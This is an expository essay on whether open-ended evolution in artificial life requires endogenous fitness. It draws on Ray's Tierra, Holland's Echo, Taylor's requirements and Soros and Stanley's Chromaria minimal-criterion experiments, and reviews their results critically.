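# Whether open-ended evolution requires endogenous fitness

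## What fitness and open-ended evolution mean

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new, and sometimes more complex, forms. The standard example is life on Earth, where new kinds of organism have kept appearing for about four billion years. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of a trillion species for microbes alone. By contrast, evolution in computers typically produces new forms for a while, then slows until nothing important in the population changes. Artificial life researchers, who study living processes by building versions of them in software, hardware and chemistry, have spent decades trying to find out what their systems lack.

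In most artificial systems a programmer scores the organisms, whereas in nature nobody does. Some researchers have long thought that this is why artificial systems lose their inventiveness. Others think a designer can keep setting the rules and still get a steady supply of novelty. Judging between these views depends on what "fitness" means and what counts as new, and both are harder to define than they seem.

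### Two senses of fitness

Evolution by natural selection requires that individuals differ (variation), that offspring resemble their parents in the ways that the parents differ (heredity), and that these differences affect who survives and reproduces (selection). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, quotes a version by the biologist John Endler, who adds that the resemblance must be at least partly independent of a shared environment. If tall plants have tall offspring only because both grow in the same rich soil, breeding from the tall plants will not make the next generation any taller on ordinary soil.

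Variation, heredity and selection don't require DNA, so a population of computer programs can have all three. Eiben and Smith make this point in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that anything with these three properties must evolve. The conditions also don't specify who or what does the selecting, so the word "fitness" has two meanings.

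An engineer who uses evolution as a design tool starts by writing a fitness function, a rule that gives each individual a numerical score used to choose which ones reproduce. In the standard procedure that Eiben and Smith describe, a program scores each candidate, then picks parents based on their scores and produces offspring by changing or recombining the parents' code. Separate software, which they call the execution manager, creates the first population, runs the cycles and ends the run. Engineers used this method to evolve an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft. Their software generated and tested thousands of designs, many of which a human expert would have been unlikely to draw, and one of the antennas flew.

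For a biologist the order is reversed. Fitness is reproductive success relative to others, and as Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016), in *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, note, nature assesses it only in retrospect: one finds out which organisms were fit by seeing which ones left offspring. (Philosophers usually prefer to speak of the offspring an organism could expect to leave, since a healthy animal that lightning kills young was merely unlucky. The contrast with a designer's score remains.)

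Designer-specified fitness, also called exogenous or extrinsic fitness, is reproductive success decided by a fitness function or another rule imposed from outside the population. Endogenous fitness, also called intrinsic or implicit fitness, is reproductive success that results from how individuals survive, copy themselves and interact inside their world, with no outside score.

An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. A simulated pond contains four creatures. In one version, the designer wants fast swimmers, so a program times the creatures, makes two copies of each of the two fastest, and deletes the four originals. In the other version, nobody times the creatures. Each starts with 10 units of stored food, divides into two when it has 20, and dies when it has none.

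| Creature | Metres swum in a minute | Copies in the timed pond | Food found per day | Food burnt per day | Number alive after ten days in the untimed pond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Both ponds contain identical creatures. A performs best in the timed pond but starves in the untimed one. D barely moves because three units of food happen to fall in its corner each day, and it is the first to divide, on day five.

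What happens to D next matters more for open-endedness. The two Ds now share the corner and get 1.5 units each, which leaves each with a gain of half a unit a day. Four Ds would get 0.75 each and slowly starve, so D's fitness depends on how many Ds there are. Taylor, in *Creativity in Evolution*, an early chapter on the subject, says this is generally true wherever individuals compete for limited resources, with an individual's fitness changing as its neighbours are born and die. A mutant that ate Ds could also survive in this pond now, but would have had little to eat before the Ds multiplied. In the timed pond, an individual's fitness doesn't depend on which others are in the water.

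### Four questions inside one term

The untimed pond still depends on its designer, who chose the figure of 20 units. The simulation, rather than the creature itself, also carries out the split when the creature's store is full. Banzhaf and colleagues warn that switching from explicit to implicit fitness sometimes only changes the vocabulary, replacing "increasing a score" with "accumulating energy".

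Whether fitness in the untimed pond is endogenous depends on which of four questions one is asking: what makes the copies, what sets the condition for reproducing, where new ways of meeting that condition come from, and whether the world is closed to outside resources. The designer can determine any one of these while something else determines the others.

Reproduction can be self-reproduction, in which individuals make their own copies, or designer-run, in which only a procedure that the designer runs and can stop makes them. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, treats copying and selection as separate processes. On his account, every evolutionary system has to generate an individual's body and behaviour from its genetic description, evaluate the result, and reproduce the successful individuals with variation. A designer can hard-code any of these processes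 or leave it to the system's own components, so a system can mix the two. *Evolution of Things* (2011) points out that bacteria bred for a medical or chemical task reproduce by themselves, but the experimenters still have to evaluate and select them. Geb, a simulated world of agents with evolving neural networks, has the opposite mixture, since Taylor classes its evaluation as intrinsic and its copying as extrinsic.

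The condition for reproducing can be a minimal criterion instead of a score. Individuals either pass or fail it, and those who pass are not ranked. The 20 units in the pond are an example. The designer can also reward difference, as in novelty search, which selects individuals for behaving differently from earlier ones. Novelty search has no goal in the usual sense, but Taylor still counts its evaluation as extrinsic because the designer supplies the method for calculating novelty. The boundary is sometimes hard to draw. Taylor classifies evaluation in Tierra, a well-known world of self-copying programs, as intrinsic, while Banzhaf and colleagues give Tierra as an example of explicit fitness for taking up a resource that all the programs share. They use it to argue that an explicit rule need not prevent open-endedness, provided that the individuals' effects on one another can still change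 how well each of them does.

A condition can also stay fixed while the ways of meeting it multiply. The eater of Ds needs its 20 units like every other creature in the pond, but it gets them in a way the designer never specified. This is a new niche, a way of surviving and reproducing that the environment, including other organisms, makes possible. By contrast, in an experiment that Taylor discusses in the earlier chapter, Danny Hillis evolved programs for sorting lists of numbers alongside a population of lists, rewarding the programs for sorting correctly and the lists for defeating them. The programs came out better and faster than programs evolved against a fixed set of lists. The lists kept getting harder and so supplied new challenges, but these were all challenges in sorting, and no individual could survive and reproduce in any other way.

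Taylor's later paper explains why the source of new challenges matters. If individuals do not affect one another and the evaluation never changes, the population improves until no available mutation can improve it further, then stays there. Better ways of generating variation can get it past that point, but it will still stop once every individual has reached the best result the fixed evaluation allows. To keep evolving, the population needs the conditions for success to keep changing, and organisms can change them by altering their surroundings or by entering arms races with one another. None of this requires organisms to copy themselves, since an arms race would continue even if a designer ran all the copying.

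Most simulated worlds are closed, so their inhabitants have only what the programmer put in. Taylor suggests opening them to outside resources, for instance by letting stock-trading agents discover and use new sources of data on the internet. A designer could still score these agents only on profit and do all the copying. The designer would then be specifying the agents' fitness without having chosen what their world contains.

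### What counts as open-ended

*Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, gives the usual informal definition that an open-ended system can continually produce novel organisms, rather than settling into a nearly stable state after which nothing fundamentally new occurs. Some researchers also require growing complexity. The workshop participants accepted that there is more than one kind of open-ended evolution and asked people to specify which kind they mean.

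Novelty is hard to define. A simulation that evolves strings of ones and zeros and favours longer strings can produce new, better-adapted strings until the computer runs out of memory, but hardly anyone wants to count this as open-ended evolution. Definitions therefore tend to require "interesting" novelty. Packard and colleagues admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective, and several groups have proposed statistics to replace it.

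"Continual" also needs qualifying, because no finite system can produce novelty for ever. Banzhaf and colleagues show that a system can reach its limit quickly when small units combine into larger ones, as cells do in animals. If every unit contains *m* units of the level below, a single unit at level *k* contains *m*<sup>*k*</sup> basic parts. If *m* is ten, one unit at the sixth level needs a million. They therefore distinguish systems that are open-ended in theory from those that are effectively open-ended, which still have room for more novelty at their current stage. They leave open whether even life on Earth can produce further levels of organisation.

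Taylor, building on Banzhaf and colleagues, sorts novelties into three kinds. Suppose an observer has written a description of a system at the start, listing the sorts of things in it and the ways they can vary. An exploratory novelty fits that description, as when a simulated creature appears with limbs of a new length, or a new vertebrate species has a different number of vertebrae. An expansive novelty requires the observer to add to the description, but the existing general concepts still cover it. Taylor's example is legged walking in a world where creatures had only slithered, since both are ways of moving forward over land. A transformational novelty requires a new concept, as when flight appears among creatures that had only moved on the ground. Evolution is open-ended in the exploratory, expansive or transformational sense if it keeps producing adaptive novelties of that kind.

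The classification depends on the description one starts from, so two people can classify the same event differently. Researchers also disagree about whether a stream of exploratory novelties, the lowest level, counts as open-ended. Banzhaf and colleagues say it does not. Taylor says it does, arguing that a fixed space of possibilities can be so large that evolution could not visit all its worthwhile points within the lifetime of the universe.

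This matters for the dispute over fitness because Taylor found that the ways organisms can influence how they and others develop, get selected and reproduce all help a population keep exploring the space of forms it already has, but don't enlarge that space. For expansive and transformational novelty he looks, more tentatively, to what the organisms are made of and to the laws of their world. Physical parts have many properties at once, so a structure that evolved for one use can turn out to have another, and parts in combination can do things that none of them does alone. Instructions put in the right order give a new algorithm, for example, although batteries joined in a row give only a higher voltage. The most impressive artificial cases he knows of come from physical devices, among them a circuit that evolved into a radio. If he is right, endogenous fitness could at most partly explain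 the more ambitious kinds of open-endedness. Creatures in a simulated world without air, for example, will not evolve flight, regardless of what copies them or sets the condition for copying.

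## The case that organisms must determine their own fitness

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, several researchers built artificial worlds in which nobody scored the organisms. They hoped that evolution would then keep producing new forms, as it does in nature. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, reports that people have often called the absence of an explicit fitness function a key ingredient of open-ended evolution, and he cites the physicist Norman Packard as an early example. Some who hold this view want only to remove the external score, while others also want organisms to copy themselves. The usual argument supports only removing the score, so the requirement that organisms copy themselves needs a separate argument.

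### How Packard, Ray and Holland put it

In his chapter on creativity, Taylor groups the model from Packard's *Intrinsic Adaptation in a Simple Model for Evolution* with others in which individuals compete for limited resources that they need to survive and propagate, with no high-level goal to evolve towards. Bedau and Seymour (1995) describe a similar world in *Adaptation of Mutation Rates in a Simple Model of Evolution*. A resource reappears periodically in a two-dimensional space, and the agents' survival and reproduction depend on how well they find it and on their metabolism. The designer supplies the resource, but no program compares the agents with a target.

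The ecologist Thomas Ray made the stronger claim in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He argued that in most simulations of evolution the organism is only a data structure, which the simulator copies if it survives selection. He thought a simulator that does the copying must also contain the criteria for selection, and that such selection "can never be as creative as natural selection". He therefore called simulations with predefined genes, alleles (the variants a gene can take) and fitness functions "dead ended, not alive". Ray lists these three restrictions together, so he doesn't attribute the dead end to fitness functions alone. A simulation without a fitness function could still run out of forms if its list of genes were fixed.

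John Holland invented the genetic algorithm, the best-known method for evolving solutions with a fitness function. In his later model, Echo, agents must gather resources before they can reproduce. Each agent has a chromosome that defines its behaviour and a reservoir that stores its resources, and agents can attack, defend themselves, trade and mate. Holland emphasised these interactions, while Ray focused on self-reproduction.

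The vocabulary varied too. Packard wrote of "intrinsic" adaptation and Ray of "implicit" fitness functions. Who first wrote "endogenous fitness" is unclear.

### The argument from fixed scores

The reasoning behind these worlds has four steps:

1. A fixed score ranks all possible forms before any of them exists.
2. A population under such a score climbs to an optimum and stops there.
3. A designer could write a new score each time this happens, but nobody can write an endless series of them.
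4. Organisms that interact keep changing what succeeds, so they supply the series themselves.

The claim that a scoring rule ranks forms in advance holds only when the score ignores the rest of the population. Let *w*(*x*) be the score of a form *x*. If *w*(*x*) is greater than *w*(*y*), then *x* beats *y* in every generation, whatever else is alive, and the designer settled this by writing the rule. If the score also depends on the population *P*, it becomes *w*(*x*, *P*). The form *x* can then beat *y* in one population and lose to it in another, so no ranking exists in advance. A designer can write this kind of rule too, as Hillis did when he tested his sorting programs on evolving lists. A ranking can also be fixed in advance when nobody scores the organisms. If they live on a steady food supply and never affect one another, the most efficient feeder always wins.

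Populations do stop improving under a fixed score, unless the score has no highest value, as with the rule that favours ever longer strings. Nobody could keep inventing new scores by hand for long, but someone could write one rule that generates them, as Hillis did for sorting problems. Experiments would have to show whether a better rule could generate challenges of many different kinds.

Ray illustrates the claim about interactions with a case like the eater of Ds in the pond. Marine algae have competed only at turning sunlight and nutrients into new cells, until a variant starts to engulf the others. Catching and digesting cells now brings success. So does avoiding being eaten, which gave no advantage before, and each new way of life creates opportunities for others in the same way.

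Interactions between organisms can keep evolution open-ended, but they don't guarantee it. Suppose a population contains forms A, B and C, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When A is common, C spreads. When C is common, B spreads, and when B is common, A spreads again. The fitness of each form keeps changing, but no new form ever appears. For evolution to be open-ended, interactions must keep creating ways to succeed that no member of the population has used before, which is a much stronger condition than fitness continuing to change.

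The argument does support the weaker conclusion that, for adaptation to continue, either the criterion for success or the ways of meeting it must keep changing. Ray made the stronger claim that whatever replicates the individuals determines their fitness. In a genetic algorithm that is the simulator, and in his own system it is the creatures themselves. This claim confuses carrying out the copying with determining when it happens. In the untimed pond, the simulation carried out every division, yet D's fitness depended on how many Ds there were.

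### Tierra

Ray's system, Tierra, makes a better case for self-reproduction than his general argument does. Tierra is a simulated computer whose inhabitants are short programs. Ray avoided a real machine's code partly because evolving, self-copying programs might become viruses that are hard to eradicate, and partly because a random change to ordinary machine code nearly always breaks it. He wrote a language that tolerates such changes better and has only 32 instructions. Its programs find places in memory by pattern instead of numerical address. For example, a jump followed by the pattern 0001 continues at the nearest 1110, even if that pattern is inside another program.

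The memory usually had room for 60,000 instructions. Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor, which he had written to debug the simulator. The operating system reserves a block of memory for each program. Other programs can read that block and run the code there, but they can't write to it.

Each program has its own simulated processor, and the system runs each processor briefly in turn. Ray could give every program the same number of instructions per turn, which favours short programs because they have less to copy. He could also make the number proportional to program length, which removes that advantage.

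To reproduce, the ancestor searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, and has the system allocate a free block of that size. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. When it runs a "divide" instruction, the system gives the copy its own processor. The first copy takes 839 processor steps and each later one takes 813.

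Mutations come from the operating system, which flips about one random bit in the memory for every 10,000 instructions the programs run, and about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions they copy. Instructions also occasionally misfire, for example by adding two instead of one. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 programs fill 80 per cent of the memory, and a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that make errors move up, so the reaper mostly removes old or faulty programs.

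In Ray's Tierra, nobody scores the programs, and a program's line survives if it leaves copies before the reaper deletes it. However, Ray decided how memory works, how programs take turns running, and how the reaper's queue is ordered.

The first parasites needed only one mutation. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the pattern 1100, and the ancestor's body ends with 1110. A flipped bit in instruction 42 turns the first pattern into the second, so the program measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only the first 45. The offspring has no copying routine, but it can find one in an ordinary program nearby, typically within 200 to 400 instructions, and run it to copy itself. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps of a run, and other forms then evolved in their presence.

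| Length in instructions | Type | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Copied itself |
| 45 | Parasite | Ran the copying routine of a nearby program |
| 79 | Resistant program | Copied itself, while parasites of length 45 died out around it |
| 51 | Later parasite | Ran a host's copying routine, and could persist among resistant programs |
| 80 | Hyperparasite, differing from the ancestor in 19 instructions | Copied itself, and also used the processors of parasites |
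| 61 | Social program | Copied itself only when next to similar programs |
| 27 | Cheat | Sat between social programs and captured control as it passed from one to the next |

Hyperparasites exploit parasites. When a parasite starts to run a hyperparasite's copying routine, control never returns to the parasite. The routine replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyperparasite's, and from then on the parasite's processor makes hyperparasites. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Social programs then evolved that saved space by relying on their neighbours' code, and cheats later invaded the population.

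Ray had programmed none of these relationships, and he wrote that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". Which programs succeeded depended on which others were present. When short programs were favoured, a parasite outcompeted the ancestor while hosts were plentiful. Once hosts became scarce, the parasite could no longer find a copying routine, made errors and went to the top of the reaper's queue. Parasites also kept the community more varied. Ray switched off mutation and started a run with ordinary programs of 20 different lengths. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest lengths were left. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's.

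The parasites depended on copying routines inside other programs. If the simulator had done the copying, there would have been no such routines to exploit. This advantage of self-reproduction has little to do with scores, and organisms could also create new ways of life without self-reproduction, by eating or trapping their neighbours.

### How the runs ended

Runs that favoured short programs ended much as the argument from fixed scores would predict. As Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports, the programs shrank to some minimum length and stayed there however long he let them continue. Runs that differed only in their random numbers stopped at different lengths, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions. A program of 22 instructions could copy itself in 146 steps, which made it 5.75 times as efficient as the ancestor, but the populations that had stopped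 at 27 or 30 never got that far. They were self-reproducing programs with no fitness function, and they got stuck anyway. By giving every program equal turns, Ray had in effect ranked short programs above long ones in advance. (He had set the mutation rate for fast improvement in these runs. At slightly lower rates the relationships among programs were richer and lasted longer.)

More happened when length brought no advantage. Programs of around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then were replaced within one or two million steps by programs of about 400 to 800 instructions. After that, quiet periods alternated with chaotic ones in which no length dominated, but program lengths stayed in roughly the same range. In another run, of 15 billion steps, Ray found a program that had evolved loop unrolling, a technique human programmers also use. It copied three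 instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, so it used fewer steps to check whether it had finished.

According to Taylor, who cites a report and a later email from Ray, every run of Tierra eventually produced only neutral new variants, which did neither better nor worse than the old ones. So self-reproduction without an outside score is not sufficient for open-ended evolution. It might still be necessary, since Tierra may have lacked some other essential ingredient.

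### New kinds of interaction

Taylor thinks Tierra lacked a way for new kinds of interaction to evolve. Ray expected freely evolving creatures to discover ways of exploiting one another, but they could discover only what the language permitted. A Tierran program can search for a pattern in a neighbour's code and can read or run that code. Parasites, resistance and hyperparasites all came from these few abilities. In his chapter on creativity, Taylor adds that parasites appeared because the design of the system and of the ancestor made them very easy for evolution to find. The parasite that arose from a single flipped bit in instruction 42 supports this.

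Many relationships that are common in nature are impossible in Tierra. A Tierran program doesn't have to collect the instructions its offspring are made of. No program is food for another, so food chains cannot form, and there is little pressure to evolve weapons and defences. Echo's agents do have to gather resources, but their chromosomes only specify choices among fixed actions, such as attack and trade. They can combine these actions in new ways but can never acquire a new one.

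Some of the most impressive results Taylor could cite in 2014 came from a system with a fitness function. Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with jointed bodies that competed in pairs for possession of a cube. He used a conventional genetic algorithm, so a program scored the contests and copied the creatures. But the creatures interacted as physical bodies under simulated Newtonian mechanics, which allows far more kinds of interaction than reading and running code does. The contests led to arms races, with complex bodies and behaviour on both sides. The creatures could not invent a different contest, so this was not open-ended evolution either. But the results suggest that the variety of possible interactions matters at least as much as the absence of a fitness function.

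Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, puts forward five features that he considers necessary and claims are sufficient:

1. Robustly reproductive individuals, which survive long enough to reproduce and help to bring about their own copying.
2. A medium in which a practically unlimited diversity of individuals and interactions could exist, at various levels of complexity.
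3. Individuals that can produce offspring more complex than themselves, either alone or together with others.
4. Mutations that often lead from one viable individual to another that is about as fit or fitter.
5. A drive for continued evolution, which comes from competition under conditions of success that keep changing.

Only the first item on this list concerns reproduction, and its requirement is weak. Taylor asks that individuals "catalyse" the production of copies, which allows considerable outside help. He does not separately require fitness to be endogenous, and he leaves open whether a designer could add a fitness function and still sustain the drive. He raises this as a practical question for anyone who wants evolution to solve a particular problem.

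The requirements can also conflict. In Core War, an earlier game, competing programs could overwrite one another. Ray banned this in Tierra, which made prolonged evolution possible. But the ban also isolated the programs from each other, which, according to Taylor, weakened the drive.

### What the designer still has to build

Thomas Miconi was sympathetic to the project but argued, as Taylor reports, that a programmer always has to design some part of reproduction in advance, even in a world of self-reproducing organisms. *The Road to Everywhere* (Miconi, 2007) presented Evosphere, a small simulated planet where three-dimensional creatures can injure one another, reproduce and evolve freely. Miconi wanted to know whether natural selection would arise there without his imposing it, and he devised a statistical test to detect it from records of the creatures' ancestry.

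In Tierra, a program copies its own instructions, but the system supplies the offspring's processor, including the registers that hold numbers while it works, and mutation can't redesign these parts. Tierran programs could not, for instance, evolve into sets of processes running in parallel, roughly the equivalent of many-celled bodies, until Ray and Kurt Thearling built that capacity into a later version.

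Taylor replies that design is a matter of degree. If a designer's procedure automatically copies part of an organism, the procedure has to specify when and how to copy it, and that part can vary only in ways the procedure allows. To remove these limits, the designer would have to build organisms entirely from components that obey the general laws of their world, with no special rules for organisms. Taylor calls such organisms fully embodied. They must reproduce themselves because their world has no separate machinery for identifying and copying them.

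Taylor's argument for self-reproduction is better than Ray's, but it concerns which bodies can evolve, while Ray's concerns who sets the criterion for success. It is also conditional, since Taylor accepts that a designer may want to give up some freedom to get a particular result more easily. It narrows Miconi's objection without removing it, because someone still has to write the laws of the artificial world. That may be acceptable, since organisms on Earth did not choose the laws of chemistry, and we still say their fitness comes from how they live.

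Full embodiment is difficult in practice. Of the systems Taylor reviews, he finds it only in the self-reproducing machines that John von Neumann designed around 1950 and in Nils Barricelli's early computer experiments. The organisms in both were very sensitive to disturbance from their surroundings, and von Neumann's were also enormously complicated. In Tierra, by contrast, the operating system protected programs from their neighbours. A fully embodied organism would have to maintain its own structure long enough to reproduce. In 2014, Taylor still considered it a major challenge to build a world of such organisms that also met the other requirements for open-ended evolution.

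## The case for a minimal criterion and opportunities that organisms create

Organisms that build and copy themselves entirely from the parts of their world are hard to make. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, argue that open-ended evolution does not need them. They would let a designer set the condition for reproducing, and even run all the copying, provided that the organisms keep creating new ways to meet the condition. To test this, they built an artificial world, Chromaria, in which coloured creatures look for somewhere to settle.

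### The four conditions

Soros and Stanley take open-ended evolution to mean the continual production of novelty. They expect complexity to grow along with it, because a process that never stops will eventually use up the possibilities at any given level of complexity. Their conditions have to fit life on Earth, but they also wanted conditions that very different worlds could meet. Assuming that a system can evolve at all, they propose that it also needs the following:

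1. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and the criterion must not be trivial.
2. The evolution of new individuals must create new opportunities to meet the criterion.
3. Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
4. Individuals must be able, in principle, to grow in size and complexity without limit.

The minimal criterion is meant to keep a population from degenerating into trivial behaviour. Soros and Stanley suggest that on Earth the criterion is to develop and maintain a working reproductive apparatus, and any lineage that loses this ability ends. The criterion must be hard enough to exclude uninteresting organisms without ruling out too many evolutionary paths. The first organism must already meet it, because otherwise nothing could reproduce and the experiment would end. Evolutionary algorithms, by contrast, often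 start with random individuals and usually give every individual at least a small chance of reproducing.

A minimal criterion alone doesn't keep evolution going. Every step from a simple organism to a complex one has to pass the criterion, so evolution can continue only if strategies that used to fail begin to succeed. Giraffes, for example, could not have evolved before there were trees. Soros and Stanley think only evolution can supply such opportunities indefinitely because, as in the argument from fixed scores, no designer could think up an endless series of tasks.

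New opportunities are useful only to organisms that find them. If organisms did not choose where to go, the program would have to put each one where it had the best chance of meeting the minimal criterion. To do that well, the programmer would need to know about opportunities that do not yet exist. Soros and Stanley conclude that any placement by the program would be arbitrary. That might not stop evolution, however. The wind drops seeds in arbitrary places, but enough of them land somewhere suitable that plants have become very diverse. Still, a seedling grows towards the light, so plants may meet the condition, which requires only that individuals play some part in deciding where they interact.

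The last condition leaves room for complexity to grow. The universe limits the size of every real organism, so in practice the condition requires that a system's way of representing organisms not impose a tighter limit. Soros and Stanley claim that the four conditions are necessary but leave open whether they are sufficient.

None of this requires organisms to copy themselves. Soros and Stanley say explicitly that the system may create the offspring, and that the criterion could be a task unrelated to copying. Ray would have disagreed, and even Taylor's weaker requirement is that individuals help bring about their own copying.

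Soros and Stanley also deliberately leave out competitive fitness. Nobody knows in advance which discoveries will lead to others, so a rule that ranks individuals may eliminate the ancestors of something interesting. A pass-or-fail criterion keeps any variant that passes, even one somewhat worse than its neighbours. They regard fitness in nature as a by-product of the criterion there, which is that an organism must make a copy of itself. They also differ from Taylor on competition, which he expects to drive continued evolution.

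### How Chromaria works

Chromaria is a flat world with a white background and a coloured border. To reproduce, a creature must find a place whose colours resemble its own and plant itself there. Its genes describe its shape, its colouring and a neural network that controls its movements. The network receives input from a compass and a 10 by 10 grid of colour sensors, half of them under the front of the body and half just ahead of it. Its outputs determine how the creature turns, how fast it moves and when it tries to plant.

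In the 2014 version, each birth goes through these steps:

1. The program takes the next parent in a queue and creates one offspring at the centre of the world.
2. The offspring has up to 200 time steps to move around, and can try to plant only once.
3. The program compares the colours of its body with those under its sensors. If they are similar enough, and the creature is not too close to where it started, the attempt succeeds. Otherwise the program removes the creature.
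4. A successful creature never moves again, and its body becomes part of the landscape. It joins the queue just ahead of its own parent, so every existing member gets a turn before it does.
5. If the queue already holds 100 members, the oldest one leaves, although its body stays in the landscape.

A creature that only just passed therefore gets its turn to reproduce in the same way as one whose colours matched perfectly.

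For the comparison, the program sorts every pixel into one of eight colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. Let *b*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of the body that has colour *i*, and *g*<sub>*i*</sub> the share of the ground under the sensors that has it. The program adds up the differences:

*D* = |*b*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>1</sub>| + |*b*<sub>2</sub> − *g*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*b*<sub>8</sub> − *g*<sub>8</sub>|

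The creature can plant if *D* is less than 1. Suppose its body is half magenta and half blue, and the ground is 40 per cent magenta, 20 per cent blue and 40 per cent white. Then *D* is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8, so it can plant. Soros and Stanley describe the permitted difference as 12.5 per cent, because they count 1 as an eighth of a possible 8. However, the body's colour shares add up to 1, as do the ground's, so *D* cannot exceed 2. A creature can therefore plant if more than half of its colouring matches the ground, which is more lenient than a 12.5 per cent limit would be.

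This leniency allows one creature to provide ground where another can plant. In a world of magenta, blue and white, an entirely black creature has nowhere to plant. A creature that is 40 per cent black and 60 per cent magenta can plant on magenta ground, with a *D* of 0.8. Its body then provides ground for a creature that is 80 per cent black and 20 per cent magenta, also with a *D* of 0.8, and an entirely black creature can plant on that one. These percentages are invented, but a similar sequence presumably occurred in the actual runs. In worlds with a magenta and blue border, mostly black creatures tended to form a ring around the middle, though none existed at the start. Under the rule, a creature more than half black cannot plant on ground that contains no black, so less black creatures must have planted first.

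### Removing the opportunities

Soros and Stanley compared this world with one in which the creatures could not sense one another. The sensors in that second world registered only the original border and background. Since the program uses the sensors to decide whether a creature may plant, no creature could give another a place to plant.

Each run needed a first creature that could already plant itself in a suitable place. Soros and Stanley bred the starting bodies by hand, picking among evolved images, then used novelty search to find a controller that could get such a body there. They prepared one seed for a world with a magenta and blue border and another for a world with a cyan and blue border. They ran each version five times from each seed, for 20 runs in all, and stopped each run after 50,000 reproductions.

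To compare the results, they recorded every creature's position at ten moments in its life and calculated how much the positions varied at each moment. The averages were as follows:

| Colours of the border | Path variance when creatures could sense one another | Path variance when they could not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan and blue | 1,272.9 | 379.8 | 3.4 |
| Magenta and blue | 1,579.4 | 625.3 | 2.5 |

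Both differences were statistically significant. Pictures of the worlds also showed creatures spreading and acquiring new colours in every standard run but in none of the others.

In Chromaria, evolution produces a much wider range of behaviour when creatures can plant on one another. But path variance measures breadth, and a population could score highly by finding many routes early in a run and repeating them until the end. Some of the increase would also occur without further invention, because the creatures have more places to go. A better test of open-endedness would be to count how often new kinds of behaviour appear late in a run and check whether they keep appearing as runs get longer.

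The comparison has a second difficulty, because the sensors that supply the ground for the colour test also guide the creature's movements. Preventing creatures from sensing one another therefore removed both opportunities to plant and information they could have used to find their way. One could separate these effects by letting creatures see each other while the program compared their colours only with the original landscape.

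Soros and Stanley say the experiment showed that open-ended evolution requires organisms to create new opportunities. It showed that Chromaria stagnates when they don't, which supports the hypothesis, but another kind of world might have a different source of new opportunities. Taylor's stock-trading agents, for example, would get some of theirs from the internet.

The 2014 experiment did not test the other three conditions. In *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros (2018) ran further experiments in Chromaria designed to validate the conditions. The requirement for unlimited complexity is especially hard to test, because any run uses only a finite amount of complexity, and a limit that no creature reaches has no effect. Chromaria has such a limit, since the genetic descriptions can keep growing but the controllers they describe can never have more than 30,448 connections.

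### How strict the criterion should be

*How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) tested the condition that organisms must meet a minimal criterion, both by varying the colour-matching rule and by removing it. The 50 runs all started from the same seed, and each lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days.

The simulated world differed somewhat from the 2014 version. Offspring now started life where their parent had planted, joined the back of the queue if they succeeded, and failed if they tried to plant during their first 25 time steps. In the runs without a criterion, every creature produced an offspring whatever it did.

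Soros and colleagues measured diversity in two ways. They divided the range of possible body colours into 216 cells and, every 250 reproductions, checked which cells the current parents occupied. The first measure is the number of separate groups the parents formed, counting neighbouring occupied cells as one group. The second is the number of cells that creatures had occupied at some point in the run. The limits on *D* in this table assume that the percentages work as they did in 2014.

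| Match required | Runs | Limit on *D* | Average number of separate colour groups | Cells occupied during a run, out of 216 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (strict) | 10 | 0.4 | 1.34 | 51 | The world changed very little |
| 87.5% (moderate) | 20 | 1 | 2.24 | 178.5 | Colours and behaviour kept changing in an orderly way |
| 75% (forgiving) | 10 | 2 | 8.59 | 216 | Behaviour was most varied, and the world less orderly |
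| No criterion | 10 | None | 12.16 | 216 | Creatures stopped trying to plant |

The criterion also affected how creatures found their way. Under the strict rule, the landscape kept its few strong colours, and creatures evolved habits such as turning left at a magenta and blue edge, then planting when they reached white. Under the moderate rule, the colours became a more confusing mixture, and some creatures ignored them, moving in a smooth arc and planting once they faced a certain direction. Without a criterion, many creatures ran into walls.

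The lenient rule is surprising if the limits in the table are right. A *D* of 2 means the body and the ground share no colour, so a creature could plant on any ground that contained a trace of one of its colours. It still had to move for a while and then try to plant, but its colouring would seldom have mattered. If so, a very weak criterion can still keep creatures behaving in interesting ways. Colour matching, which is how Chromarians are supposed to create opportunities for one another, would also have had little to do with the most varied runs.

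Soros and colleagues conclude from runs without a minimal criterion that one is necessary. However, those runs had no selection of any kind, since every creature got offspring whether or not it could plant. Anyone who thinks selection maintains useful behaviour, including Ray, would expect creatures to lose the ability to plant under those conditions. Showing that evolution needs a pass-or-fail criterion in particular would require comparing it with another form of selection, such as competition for food.

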